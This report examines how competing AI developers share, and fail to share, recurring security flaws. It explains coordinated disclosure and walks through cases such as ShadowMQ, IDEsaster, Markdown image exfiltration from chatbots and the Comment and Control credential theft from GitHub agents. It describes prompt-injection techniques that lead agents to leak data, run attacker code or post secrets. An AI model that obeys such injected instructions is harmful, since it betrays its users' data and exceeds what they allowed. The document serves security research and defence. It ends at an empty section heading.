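# How competing AI developers share, and fail to share, recurring security flaws

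## What a vulnerability pattern is and how software flaws are disclosed

Competing AI companies build their products in much the same way, and those products tend to have the same security flaws. A weakness that a researcher finds in one company's chatbot or coding assistant often turns up in a rival's, sometimes years after the first company fixed it. Software makers have dealt with shared flaws for decades, usually through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the affected companies first and the public later, on an agreed date. This process is harder for AI products, partly because several companies may have to act at once and partly because developers can't repair a language model the way they repair ordinary code.

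### Four terms and one example

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a product for recruiters. The product gives a large language model (an AI system that produces text) an instruction to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it.

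Suppose company A sells this product and company B sells a rival one. A *vulnerability* is a specific flaw in a specific product that someone could exploit. In A's product, the vulnerability is that text inside a CV can dictate the verdict on it. If B's product handles CVs the same way, it has a vulnerability of its own. Both are instances of a *vulnerability pattern*, or flaw class, which is a kind of flaw, with one cause, that appears in several products. The candidate's *attack technique* is to hide an instruction in a document that a model will read. An *incident* is an event that has caused harm, such as one of A's customers hiring an unqualified person because of a doctored CV.

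Confusing vulnerabilities, patterns, techniques and incidents hides the problem. When company A fixes its product, one vulnerability disappears, but the pattern survives in company B's product and the technique still works there, even if neither company has ever had an incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts public sources on AI security along similar lines, into records of vulnerabilities, records of incidents and descriptions of what attackers do. Usage varies, however. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems in AI systems, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for anything that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intends harm.

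The same vulnerability pattern can affect most of the products in a market. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security firm Adversa AI examined 11 popular tools that write code or operate a computer for a user, and found a flaw it named GuardFall in ten of them. These tools check each command with a filter before running it. Bash, the program that runs the command, interprets the text differently from the filter, so a command can pass the filter and then become destructive when Bash expands it. Only one tool, Continue, blocked every bypass Adversa AI tried.

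### Where flaws arise in an AI product

The recruiting product is built around a model, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets through training. The application around the model is ordinary code that fetches the CV, joins it to the instruction to form a prompt, and handles the model's answer. Many products also give the model tools, which let it send an email, search a database or run a command, for example. A product in which the model chooses its own steps and tools is called an agent. Server software loads the model and answers requests, and it can have the same faults as any other server program, such as a missing password check.

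The candidate's trick depends on several of these parts. The application has to put the hidden line into the prompt, the model has to follow it, and the application or a tool has to act on the result before an invitation goes out. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the same point with an assistant that summarises security alerts, where the remedy is "not a single model patch". The failure comes from how retrieved documents, prompts, tool permissions and the surrounding workflow interact. Repairing it may mean labelling outside content as untrusted, restricting the tools, and requiring a person to confirm before the assistant downgrades an alert. Two products that run on the same model can therefore differ a good deal in how exposed they are.

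### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the trouble with patching

The CV trick is an example of *prompt injection*, in which an AI system receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection is "indirect" when the text sits in a web page, file or message, so the attacker needs no access to the product. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

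The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. On a poorly written website, a visitor can type a database command into a search box and the database will run it. Programmers can fully prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

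David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model receives the instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process enforces a separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize genuine instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely but don't remove the cause. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can always rephrase. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

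That is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but events in 2026 have given little reason to drop it. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the obvious remedy, training agents on more prompt-injection attacks, had made them easier to hijack.

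A successful attack can do more damage when the model can call tools. David C advises designers to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. The developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Meta's "rule of two" would allow an agent at most two of these properties in a session without human approval. According to Poireault, Fogel considers both ideas useful for containing damage but warns that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

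Jailbreaks are hard to patch for a related reason. A programmer who finds a bug in code can change the faulty line and cheaply rebuild the program. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that a model's weights have no such clear link to its behaviour, so there is no faulty line to change. A developer can train the model further on safe answers or try to make it "unlearn" something, but neither method is robust. A filter on the model's output is quick to add, but it works only on the developer's own service, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. Zingg and colleagues think a robust repair would probably require retraining the model, which is expensive.

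"Fixed" therefore means something different for a model than for code. A code repair can close a hole for a reason that engineers can state and check, while a repaired model typically resists the reported attack more often than before but may still fail against a slightly different wording. Companies have not settled how to treat this difference. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, calls it an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from traditional software flaws. It found that vendors were less consistent about accepting reports of vulnerabilities in models.

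### Disclosure between a finder and one company

CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure as gathering information from the people who find flaws, coordinating who shares it with whom, and disclosing the flaw and its remedy to the people concerned, including the public. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such cases since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives more practical detail in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

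Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text can steer A's recruiting product. The researcher sends A a summary of the flaw and a minimal demonstration through the channel named in A's disclosure policy. A good policy also contains a research safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test the product in good faith. A acknowledges the report, within two or three business days if it follows CISA's suggestion. Its staff then reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. The process can stop there if A decides that the behaviour is not a vulnerability.

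If A accepts the report, the two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret while A prepares a fix. The embargo protects customers only as long as nobody else finds the flaw. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes such rediscovery as relatively rare in the documented record, but Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, had more than one finder and for a while had two identifiers. CISA therefore warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk.

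A then writes a fix, which might strip hidden text from CVs and require a recruiter to confirm each approval. CISA recommends letting the researcher check the fix, and also asks development teams to look for other examples of the same class of flaw. The second recommendation addresses the pattern, but A's team can search only its own company's code, so it can't check B's product.

Next, A obtains a CVE identifier, a public number for the vulnerability, from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which may be A itself. A includes the number in its advisory, the public notice of the flaw. CISA's model advisory covers the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, the remedy and whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. Some companies instead ship a "silent fix", which repairs the product without disclosing the flaw. Customers then have less reason to update, and rivals don't learn about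 the flaw.

The last step is deploying the fix. If A runs the product on its own servers, it can update everyone at once. If customers run their own copies, they have to install the fix themselves, and they have little time because attackers can read the advisory too. Digital Today's *US government cuts deadline to 3 days for top AI-era cyber flaws* reports that US federal agencies must now patch or disable software with the highest-risk flaws within three days.

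### When several companies have the same flaw

A flaw can also involve several companies, and CERT/CC distinguishes two ways this happens. In a vertical supply chain, several products contain the same faulty component. The component's maker writes one fix, and the other companies have to build it into their products. In a horizontal supply chain, several companies have made the same mistake independently, or copied it from the same tutorial, and each must write its own fix. Horizontal cases are harder to coordinate. In one involving faulty encryption checks in Android apps, CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 affected apps and dealt with thousands of vendors.

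CERT/CC adds that horizontal cases are rare, but they may not be rare among AI products. Prompt injection arises from how language models process text, so every company that feeds untrusted text to a model has to build its own defences. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also warns that AI failures may transfer between models and systems, and that several parties may have a role in mitigating them.

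In the recruiting case, B needs to hear of the flaw before A publishes. Once A's advisory explains that hidden text in a CV could change the outcome, anyone can try the same thing on B's product the same day. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, warns vendors in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that publishing a fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' products. The safest course is for all the affected companies to publish together, which a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can arrange.

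Every company added to an embargo is another possible leak, and the slowest one delays the rest. According to CERT/CC, a coordinator will almost certainly either miss an affected vendor or make vendors with finished fixes wait for the others. Vendors' disclosure policies may also be incompatible, a common problem with its own entry in CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. FIRST's reasons why vendors withhold information from their peers include perceived competitive advantage and not knowing which peers have the flaw.

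Two older cases from FIRST show how long a pattern can last. Httpoxy, a flaw in a common way of connecting web servers to programs, was first discovered in 2001. It was rediscovered many times, but knowledge of it did not spread far enough, and nobody investigated its effect across implementations until 2016, when an exploit appeared in the wild and the flaw received 14 CVE identifiers. The other flaw was in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. In 1999, the DNS program djbdns had a defence against a particular attack, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists. Many developers of other DNS programs still did not add the defence until a practical exploit appeared in 2008.

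Several catalogues and organisations help people share this knowledge. CVE, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability in a particular product its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, names kinds of flaw, so that readers can see when two numbered vulnerabilities have the same cause. MITRE ATLAS describes the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. The OWASP lists, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, rank the main risks in language-model and agent applications for developers. An ISAC, or Information Sharing and Analysis Center, lets companies in one industry exchange threat information.

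Under all of these, the person who finds a flaw still has to tell each company. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on to others by default, so a researcher whose finding affects five developers has to report it five times. When one developer learns of a flaw, how do its rivals find out, and do they then fix it?

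## How the same flaw ends up in rival products

Competing products usually share a flaw for one of three reasons. One team copies another's faulty code, several teams build on the same older software, or separate teams make the same design mistake independently. An attack made for one model can also work on another that shares no code with it. How a flaw came to be shared affects who could have warned whom. A programmer who copies a file knows where it came from, but two teams that made the same mistake may know nothing about each other's code.

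### Copied code: ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, a security software company, examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. The parts of such a system often run on separate machines and send each other data. Llama Stack sent this data with ZeroMQ, a common messaging library, and received it with the library's `recv_pyobj` function. That function passes whatever arrives to pickle, Python's built-in tool for turning stored bytes back into objects. Pickle can run code while it does this, which is acceptable when the bytes come from a trusted program. But Llama Stack accepted them over an unauthenticated network connection, so anyone who could reach the connection could run their own code on the server.

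Meta patched the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. Oligo suspected that other inference servers, the software that runs a model, had the same flaw, so it searched them. It found nearly the same code in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source servers that many companies use, and in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project. In November 2025 it published the flaws together under the name ShadowMQ.

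Developers plainly copied some of this code from other projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server includes logic borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo offers no evidence that vLLM or NVIDIA took code from Meta, and their programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about `recv_pyobj`, and that coding assistants tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

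vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular each made their own fix, seven or eight months after Meta's. In May 2025, vLLM switched its users to a newer engine without the flaw (CVE-2025-30165), and NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on incoming messages (CVE-2025-23254). In June, Modular replaced pickle with another data format (CVE-2025-60455). When Oligo published its analysis, Microsoft had not patched Sarathi-Serve. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged the analysis, but their fixes were incomplete. SGLang lists xAI, AMD, NVIDIA, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS among its adopters, so an unrepaired flaw in it could reach several competing companies.

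Flaws in copied code are harder to track and fix than flaws in a shared library. If SGLang had used vLLM as a library, its maintainers could have installed the repaired version, and a security scanner could have matched the old version to its CVE identifier. A copied file has no such link to the original, so a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of vLLM will find nothing wrong with SGLang. In CERT/CC's terms, ShadowMQ has to be handled as a horizontal case, even though some of the code has a common source. The comment at the top of SGLang's file showed where the code came from, but it took an outside firm to make the connection.

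The number of servers at risk is less clear. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. The attack works only if the program behind the connection uses pickle, so probably far fewer servers were vulnerable.

### Shared foundations: IDEsaster

Programmers write code in an editor called an integrated development environment, or IDE. Most AI coding assistants are either add-ons for an existing editor or modified versions of one. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that the researcher Ari Marzouk had spent six months testing these products and had found more than 30 vulnerabilities, which he named IDEsaster. Every product he tested was vulnerable, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Of the flaws he found, 24 had CVE identifiers.

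In his attacks, the attacker uses hidden text to take control of the assistant, which then uses a tool that needs no approval from the user to trigger an ordinary feature of the editor. One such feature checks JSON files. A JSON file can name a schema, a description of the fields it should contain, which the editor downloads automatically, even from a website. This is harmless when a programmer has written the file, but an assistant under an attacker's control can read a confidential document and then write a JSON file whose schema is on the attacker's site. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the confidential data with the request.

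Another feature lets a settings file set which program the editor uses for a routine job, such as checking code for errors. If the assistant changes that setting to point at a malicious file, the editor runs the file. A variant uses the files that describe a whole workspace. Both attacks require the assistant to write files without the user's approval, which the affected products allow by default for files inside the project.

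The Hacker News matched these three attacks to products. A dash means that it did not list the product for that attack.

| Product | Data leak through a schema | Code execution through settings | Code execution through workspace files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-54130 | CVE-2025-61590 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | CVE-2025-53536 | CVE-2025-58372 |
| GitHub Copilot | Vulnerable, no identifier | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-64660 |
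| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE-2025-55012 | – |
| Kiro | Vulnerable, no identifier | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

Marzouk blames companies' threat assessments, which examine the assistant but ignore the editor beneath it: "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years." The features had been reasonably safe because only the programmer could trigger them. Adding an agent that takes instructions from strangers changed that, even though the editor's code stayed the same. It also left nobody with an obvious duty to fix the problem, because the editor works as its makers intended and has no faulty component that one supplier could repair for everyone. Each assistant's developer has to decide which features need confirmation.

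At least one of these attacks was already public. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, spent August 2025 publishing flaws in AI agents from rival companies, which Willison listed by date in *The Summer of Johann*. On 12 August, Rehberger described how a hidden instruction could make GitHub Copilot edit a configuration file and then run an attacker's code (CVE-2025-53773 in the table). The day before, he had shown a leak in Claude Code, which ran a few network commands such as `ping` and `dig` without asking the user. These commands look up domain names, and a lookup can carry data to whoever controls the domain. Amazon Q Developer also ran `ping` and `dig` without confirmation until version 1.24.0, according to AWS (2025). AWS thanked Rehberger's blog, the security firm HiddenLayer, and Marzouk for their work on this and related problems.

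Rival agents also share the command shell, the program that carries out typed commands. GuardFall came from a mismatch between the agents' filters and Bash, and a presentation at Black Hat (2026), a security conference, described the same problem in PowerShell, the Windows counterpart. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, checked each line by listing the commands in it. But PowerShell is also a full programming language and can start a program in ways that don't count as commands, so the check missed them. The speakers counted 15 command-injection findings across Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Kiro and Microsoft's Copilot for Visual Studio Code. Only two had CVE identifiers, both for Claude Code.

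### The same design mistake: images that leak a conversation

Some flaws recur for reasons other than copying or common foundations. In the longest-running example, companies have built the same leak into one chatbot after another since 2023, apparently without any shared code.

Chatbots write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. Markdown identifies an image by its web address, and the user's browser fetches the image from that address as soon as the answer appears. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the chatbot reads. These instructions can make the model add an image from the attacker's server, with a summary of the conversation in the image's address. When the browser requests the image, it sends the summary to the attacker. The user does not have to click anything, and an image one pixel wide is practically invisible.

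Rehberger reported this leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and in ChatGPT to OpenAI at about the same time. Roman Samoilenko published a version for ChatGPT within days, and Willison (2023) drew attention to it on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. From that date, any chatbot developer could have read about the pattern.

Microsoft was the first to fix the flaw. In *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, Rehberger writes that the company notified him of a fix on 15 June, 68 days after his report. The fix included a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. Anthropic fixed the flaw in 14 days in July. According to another post on the blog, *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude stopped loading such images automatically and instead showed a button for the user to click.

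OpenAI had meanwhile told Rehberger that it would not fix the flaw. In November 2023 he built a tic-tac-toe chatbot on ChatGPT that sent the player's conversation to an outside server. By his account, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, he reported the chatbot on 13 November, and OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two further messages. He then published a video.

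OpenAI began to act in December, about eight months after the first report. ChatGPT's web page now checked with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before loading the image. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* called this a step in the right direction but not a full fix. The iPhone app lacked the check. On the web, Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, enough to leak data slowly.

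Google had the same leak in at least five products. Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* describes how Rehberger reported the leak in a developer tool on 30 August 2023. Google accepted the report within 22 minutes. Less than three weeks later, it launched Bard Extensions, which let its Bard chatbot read a user's email and documents. Rehberger and two collaborators demonstrated the leak in Bard less than 24 hours after the launch, according to Singh, writing for the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Google confirmed fixes for both products on 19 October.

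Google was slower to fix NotebookLM, its tool for questioning uploaded documents. Rehberger reported the flaw on 4 December 2023, and Google confirmed it but still had no fix 132 days later, when he published Embrace the Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*. Google Labs then contacted him, and a fix was in place by 19 April 2024, within about five days of the post. Google's security team also gave no date for fixing the leak in AI Studio, so Rehberger tagged a Google employee on the social network X, and the company fixed it within 24 hours, according to Embrace the Red. He also found the flaw in Google Colab, a service for running code, and warned Google that it would become serious once Colab fed whole notebooks to its model. Google fixed it before that happened, and Embrace the Red describes the case as a success for early reporting.

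Amazon Q for Business had a milder form of the flaw, in which the user had to click a link. Rehberger reported it on the same day as the NotebookLM flaw, and Embrace the Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* dates the worldwide fix to 29 December, 25 days later. He reported the flaw in Copilot Chat to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, on 25 February 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix on 12 June, according to Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. GitHub had told him in March that it was already tracking the bug internally. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, called it "the same vulnerability we see time and time again" and listed ChatGPT, Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and NotebookLM as earlier examples.

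A year later Rehberger tried Amp Code, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. According to Embrace the Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, a demonstration he had made long before for other products worked on Amp as well. Sourcegraph fixed the problem quickly after he reported it on 14 June 2025.

| Product | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 |
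| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Early April 2023 | December 2023, in part | About 8 months |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 |
| Vertex AI (Google) | 30 August 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | At most 50 |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | At most 30 |
| Amazon Q for Business | 4 December 2023 | 29 December 2023 | 25 |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 4 December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 | At most 137 |
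| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | At most 108 |
| ChatGPT, ways round the fix | October 2024 | Some still open in 2025 | – |
| Amp Code (Sourcegraph) | 14 June 2025 | "Quickly" | – |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, again | June 2025 | By 14 August 2025 | About 2 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | – | By 16 June 2026 | – |

Repair times do not get steadily shorter, although one would expect them to if companies were learning from each other. The cases are also not a fair sample, since Rehberger reported nearly all of them himself and others who reported flaws may have had different experiences. The "at most" figures count up to the day the company confirmed a fix, but the fix may have been in place earlier.

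### Fixes that left the same gap

Several companies also made the same mistake when fixing the leak. The usual fix is to load images only from trusted sites, but this fails if an attacker can use one of those sites to receive data.

Bard already had such a list when Rehberger tested it. The list included Google's own domains, and anyone can publish a small program on one of them through Apps Script. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how he used such a program to record whatever data the images delivered. OpenAI's check treated addresses under Microsoft's windows.net as safe, although anyone can rent storage there and read the logs. Rehberger had reported some ways around the check in October 2024 and was surprised to find them still working when he wrote Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in 2025. By then ChatGPT kept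 a history of the user's past conversations, so the leak exposed more than it had in 2023.

Tenable (2025), a security company, rediscovered the gap. It reported a similar way around OpenAI's check on 10 December 2024, about two months after Rehberger's report, and learned of his work only afterwards.

GitHub's repair of Copilot Chat held for about a year. In June 2025, Mayraz (2025) found that an attacker could use GitHub's own infrastructure to bypass its content security policy and steal source code from private projects. GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, a fix that BeyondMachines' *CamoLeak* dates to 14 August.

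In 2026, the same kind of flaw turned up in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's main office assistant. Embrace the Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers one case, CVE-2026-24299, and traces its history to the Bing Chat report three years earlier. The security firm Varonis found another, which it named SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a link could carry an instruction straight into Copilot's search, and the browser then requested an image before Copilot's filter had removed it. The request got past the content security policy by going through Bing, whose domains Microsoft had also exempted in its 2023 repair of Bing Chat. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click a link.

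OpenAI has since published a different approach in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The company argues that lists of trusted sites are not enough, partly because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. ChatGPT now checks whether the exact address appears in an index of public web pages, compiled without access to anyone's conversations. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain private information from it. If the address is not in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or asks the user before opening it. OpenAI presents this as one of several layers of defence and expects attackers to keep adapting.

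### Comment and Control

The image leak was public almost from the beginning. In a newer case, three companies learned privately of a shared pattern and told their customers very little.

GitHub is a website where programmers store code, discuss problems in posts called issues, and propose changes in pull requests. Its Actions service can start a program whenever someone opens an issue or pull request, and companies now use it to run AI agents that review code or sort issues. These agents read text written by strangers while having access to the project's secrets, such as the keys for calling a paid AI service or changing the code.

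Aonan Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) showed that hidden or disguised instructions in that text could make three agents reveal such secrets. Guan began with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which placed the title of a pull request directly in the model's prompt. An instruction in the title made the agent read its own keys and post them as a "security finding". Guan then tested the same idea on other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own key in a comment on an issue. GitHub's Copilot Agent had three extra defences, which hid secrets from the commands it ran, scanned its output for them and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three with instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub does not display.

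By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when the pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the code, so the attack works only if the project's owners have relaxed that rule. With Copilot, someone on the project also has to assign the issue to the agent. An outsider could attack the Anthropic and Google agents without anyone on the project doing anything further.

All three companies paid Guan, but none changed the basic design. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic paid $100 in November, expanded the security notes in its documentation, and blocked the one command that Guan had used, though he points out that another command gets the same result. Anthropic told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".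 Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google added warnings to the agent's instructions but left its tools as they were. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub paid $500 in March 2026 and described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

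When Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or a CVE identifier. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes him as certain that some users were still "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning their projects were set to keep using an old release. Without an identifier, a security scanner could not have alerted them. Because the vendors kept quiet, customers and rival developers depended on Guan to learn of the flaw.

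They had an earlier hint, although Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one prompt-injection pattern across three major agents. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported on PromptPwnd, a class of flaw in which hidden text takes over AI agents connected to GitHub Actions. Rein Daelman of the security firm Aikido warned then that any project using AI to sort issues or label pull requests was at risk.

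### The sequel in August 2026

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Novee presented more flaws of this kind. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that one malicious GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow that used Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Codex. OpenAI had now joined Anthropic and Google among the affected developers. This time the flaws had CVE identifiers, but the official records show that the identifiers existed before August and do not cover the flaws Guan found in April.

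The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), dated 23 June, records a flaw in Claude Code as CVE-2026-54316, with a severity of 6.0. Claude Code could fetch any page on huggingface.co, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. Anyone can create a project on that site and see how often its files are downloaded, so an attacker who had slipped instructions into Claude Code could make it download certain files in a pattern that encoded stolen data. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. As in Bard, where Rehberger had shown the same weakness two and a half years earlier, the list of trusted sites included one an attacker could use. The record does not cover the more serious problem that SC Media attributes to Novee's work on Claude Code, in which a hidden instruction in an issue led the agent to run code.

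Google's identifier, CVE-2026-12537, has the maximum severity score of 10. Google's advisory, the GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), came out on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, and described two problems. When Gemini CLI ran automatically, it trusted settings files in whatever project it was examining, so a stranger's pull request could include a file that made it run code. In one mode it also ignored the detailed limits that users had set on its commands, which left it open to prompt injection from an issue. Version 0.39.1 fixed both problems. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), dated 24 June, describes only the settings-file problem, although the command limits are closer to what Guan had attacked.

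The credits suggest that several people had found the same flaw. Google's advisory thanks Elad Meged of Novee and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, and the CVE record names Meged and Devansh Batham. OpenAI's Codex had also had a flaw much like the settings-file one, CVE-2025-61260, which The Hacker News described in December 2025. Codex started commands listed in a project's own configuration files without asking permission. Anyone at Google who read about that flaw had more than four months to check Gemini CLI for the same problem before Google's advisory came out.

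### Failure to tell and failure to act

These cases involve two failures. In a *failure to tell*, somebody knows about a pattern but a rival developer has no way to learn of it, perhaps because the first company fixed its product silently. In a *failure to act*, the product has the flaw even though the pattern is public or the developer has received its own report. More sharing would help with the first failure, but it would do little for a company that has already read the report and closed it, as OpenAI did in 2023.

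The image leak is mostly a case of Google failing to act on a flaw it already knew about. Bard Extensions launched five months after the pattern became public, and Google's security staff had accepted a report about it in Vertex AI three weeks before the launch. Comment and Control began as a failure to disclose, since Anthropic knew of the pattern from October 2025 and the public heard of it only in December, from other people. As the months passed, it became a failure to act. GitHub seems to have known about the weakness in its own agent before Guan wrote to the company.

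Much of IDEsaster fits neither description. Before Marzouk looked, nobody seems to have noticed that an editor could leak data through a schema, so companies would have had no warning to pass on.

The two failures also overlap, because public information doesn't always reach the people who need it. Anthropic, Amazon and Sourcegraph all shipped products with a publicly documented leak. Months of blog posts had not led them to fix it, but all three did so promptly once Rehberger wrote to them. A private channel between developers might therefore prevent some failures to act as well, if warnings reach the team building the next product and not just the team that fixed the last one.

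The table shows the result of the test for each case. It shows whether the pattern was public when the next product shipped with it or, if the product is older than the publication, how long the flaw remained after publication.

| Next product with the flaw | Was the pattern already public? | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server (ShadowMQ) | Unclear at shipping; Meta's fix came 7 to 8 months before theirs | Probably to act |
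| SGLang (ShadowMQ) | Unclear at shipping; its maintainers later received Oligo's analysis | To act |
| Coding assistants (IDEsaster) | Mostly no; the settings attack on Copilot was public from August 2025 | Mostly neither |
| ChatGPT (image leak) | No, but OpenAI had a report in April 2023 and declined to fix it | To act |
| Bard Extensions (image leak) | Yes, for 5 months | To act |
| Amazon Q for Business (leak through links) | Yes, for about 7 months, in the image form | To act |
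| Amp Code (image leak) | Yes, for 2 years by the time of the report | To act |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026 (image leak) | Yes, for 3 years, though the route past the filter was new | To act |
| Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent (Comment and Control) | Not at first; Anthropic knew from October 2025, the public from December | To tell, then to act |
| Gemini CLI (settings files) | Codex's similar flaw was public for over 4 months before Google's advisory | To act |
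| Claude Code (trusted site open to attackers) | Yes, from the Bard case in 2023 | To act |

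## How often flaws recur and what late notice costs

The documented cases of shared flaws come mostly from a few researchers who went looking for them, so they don't show how common such flaws are. Other researchers have measured how often an attack made for one model works on another, and how often two people independently find the same flaw in ordinary software. Estimating the harm from a late warning would require knowing how long rival AI developers take to find the same flaw, which nobody has measured.

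### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

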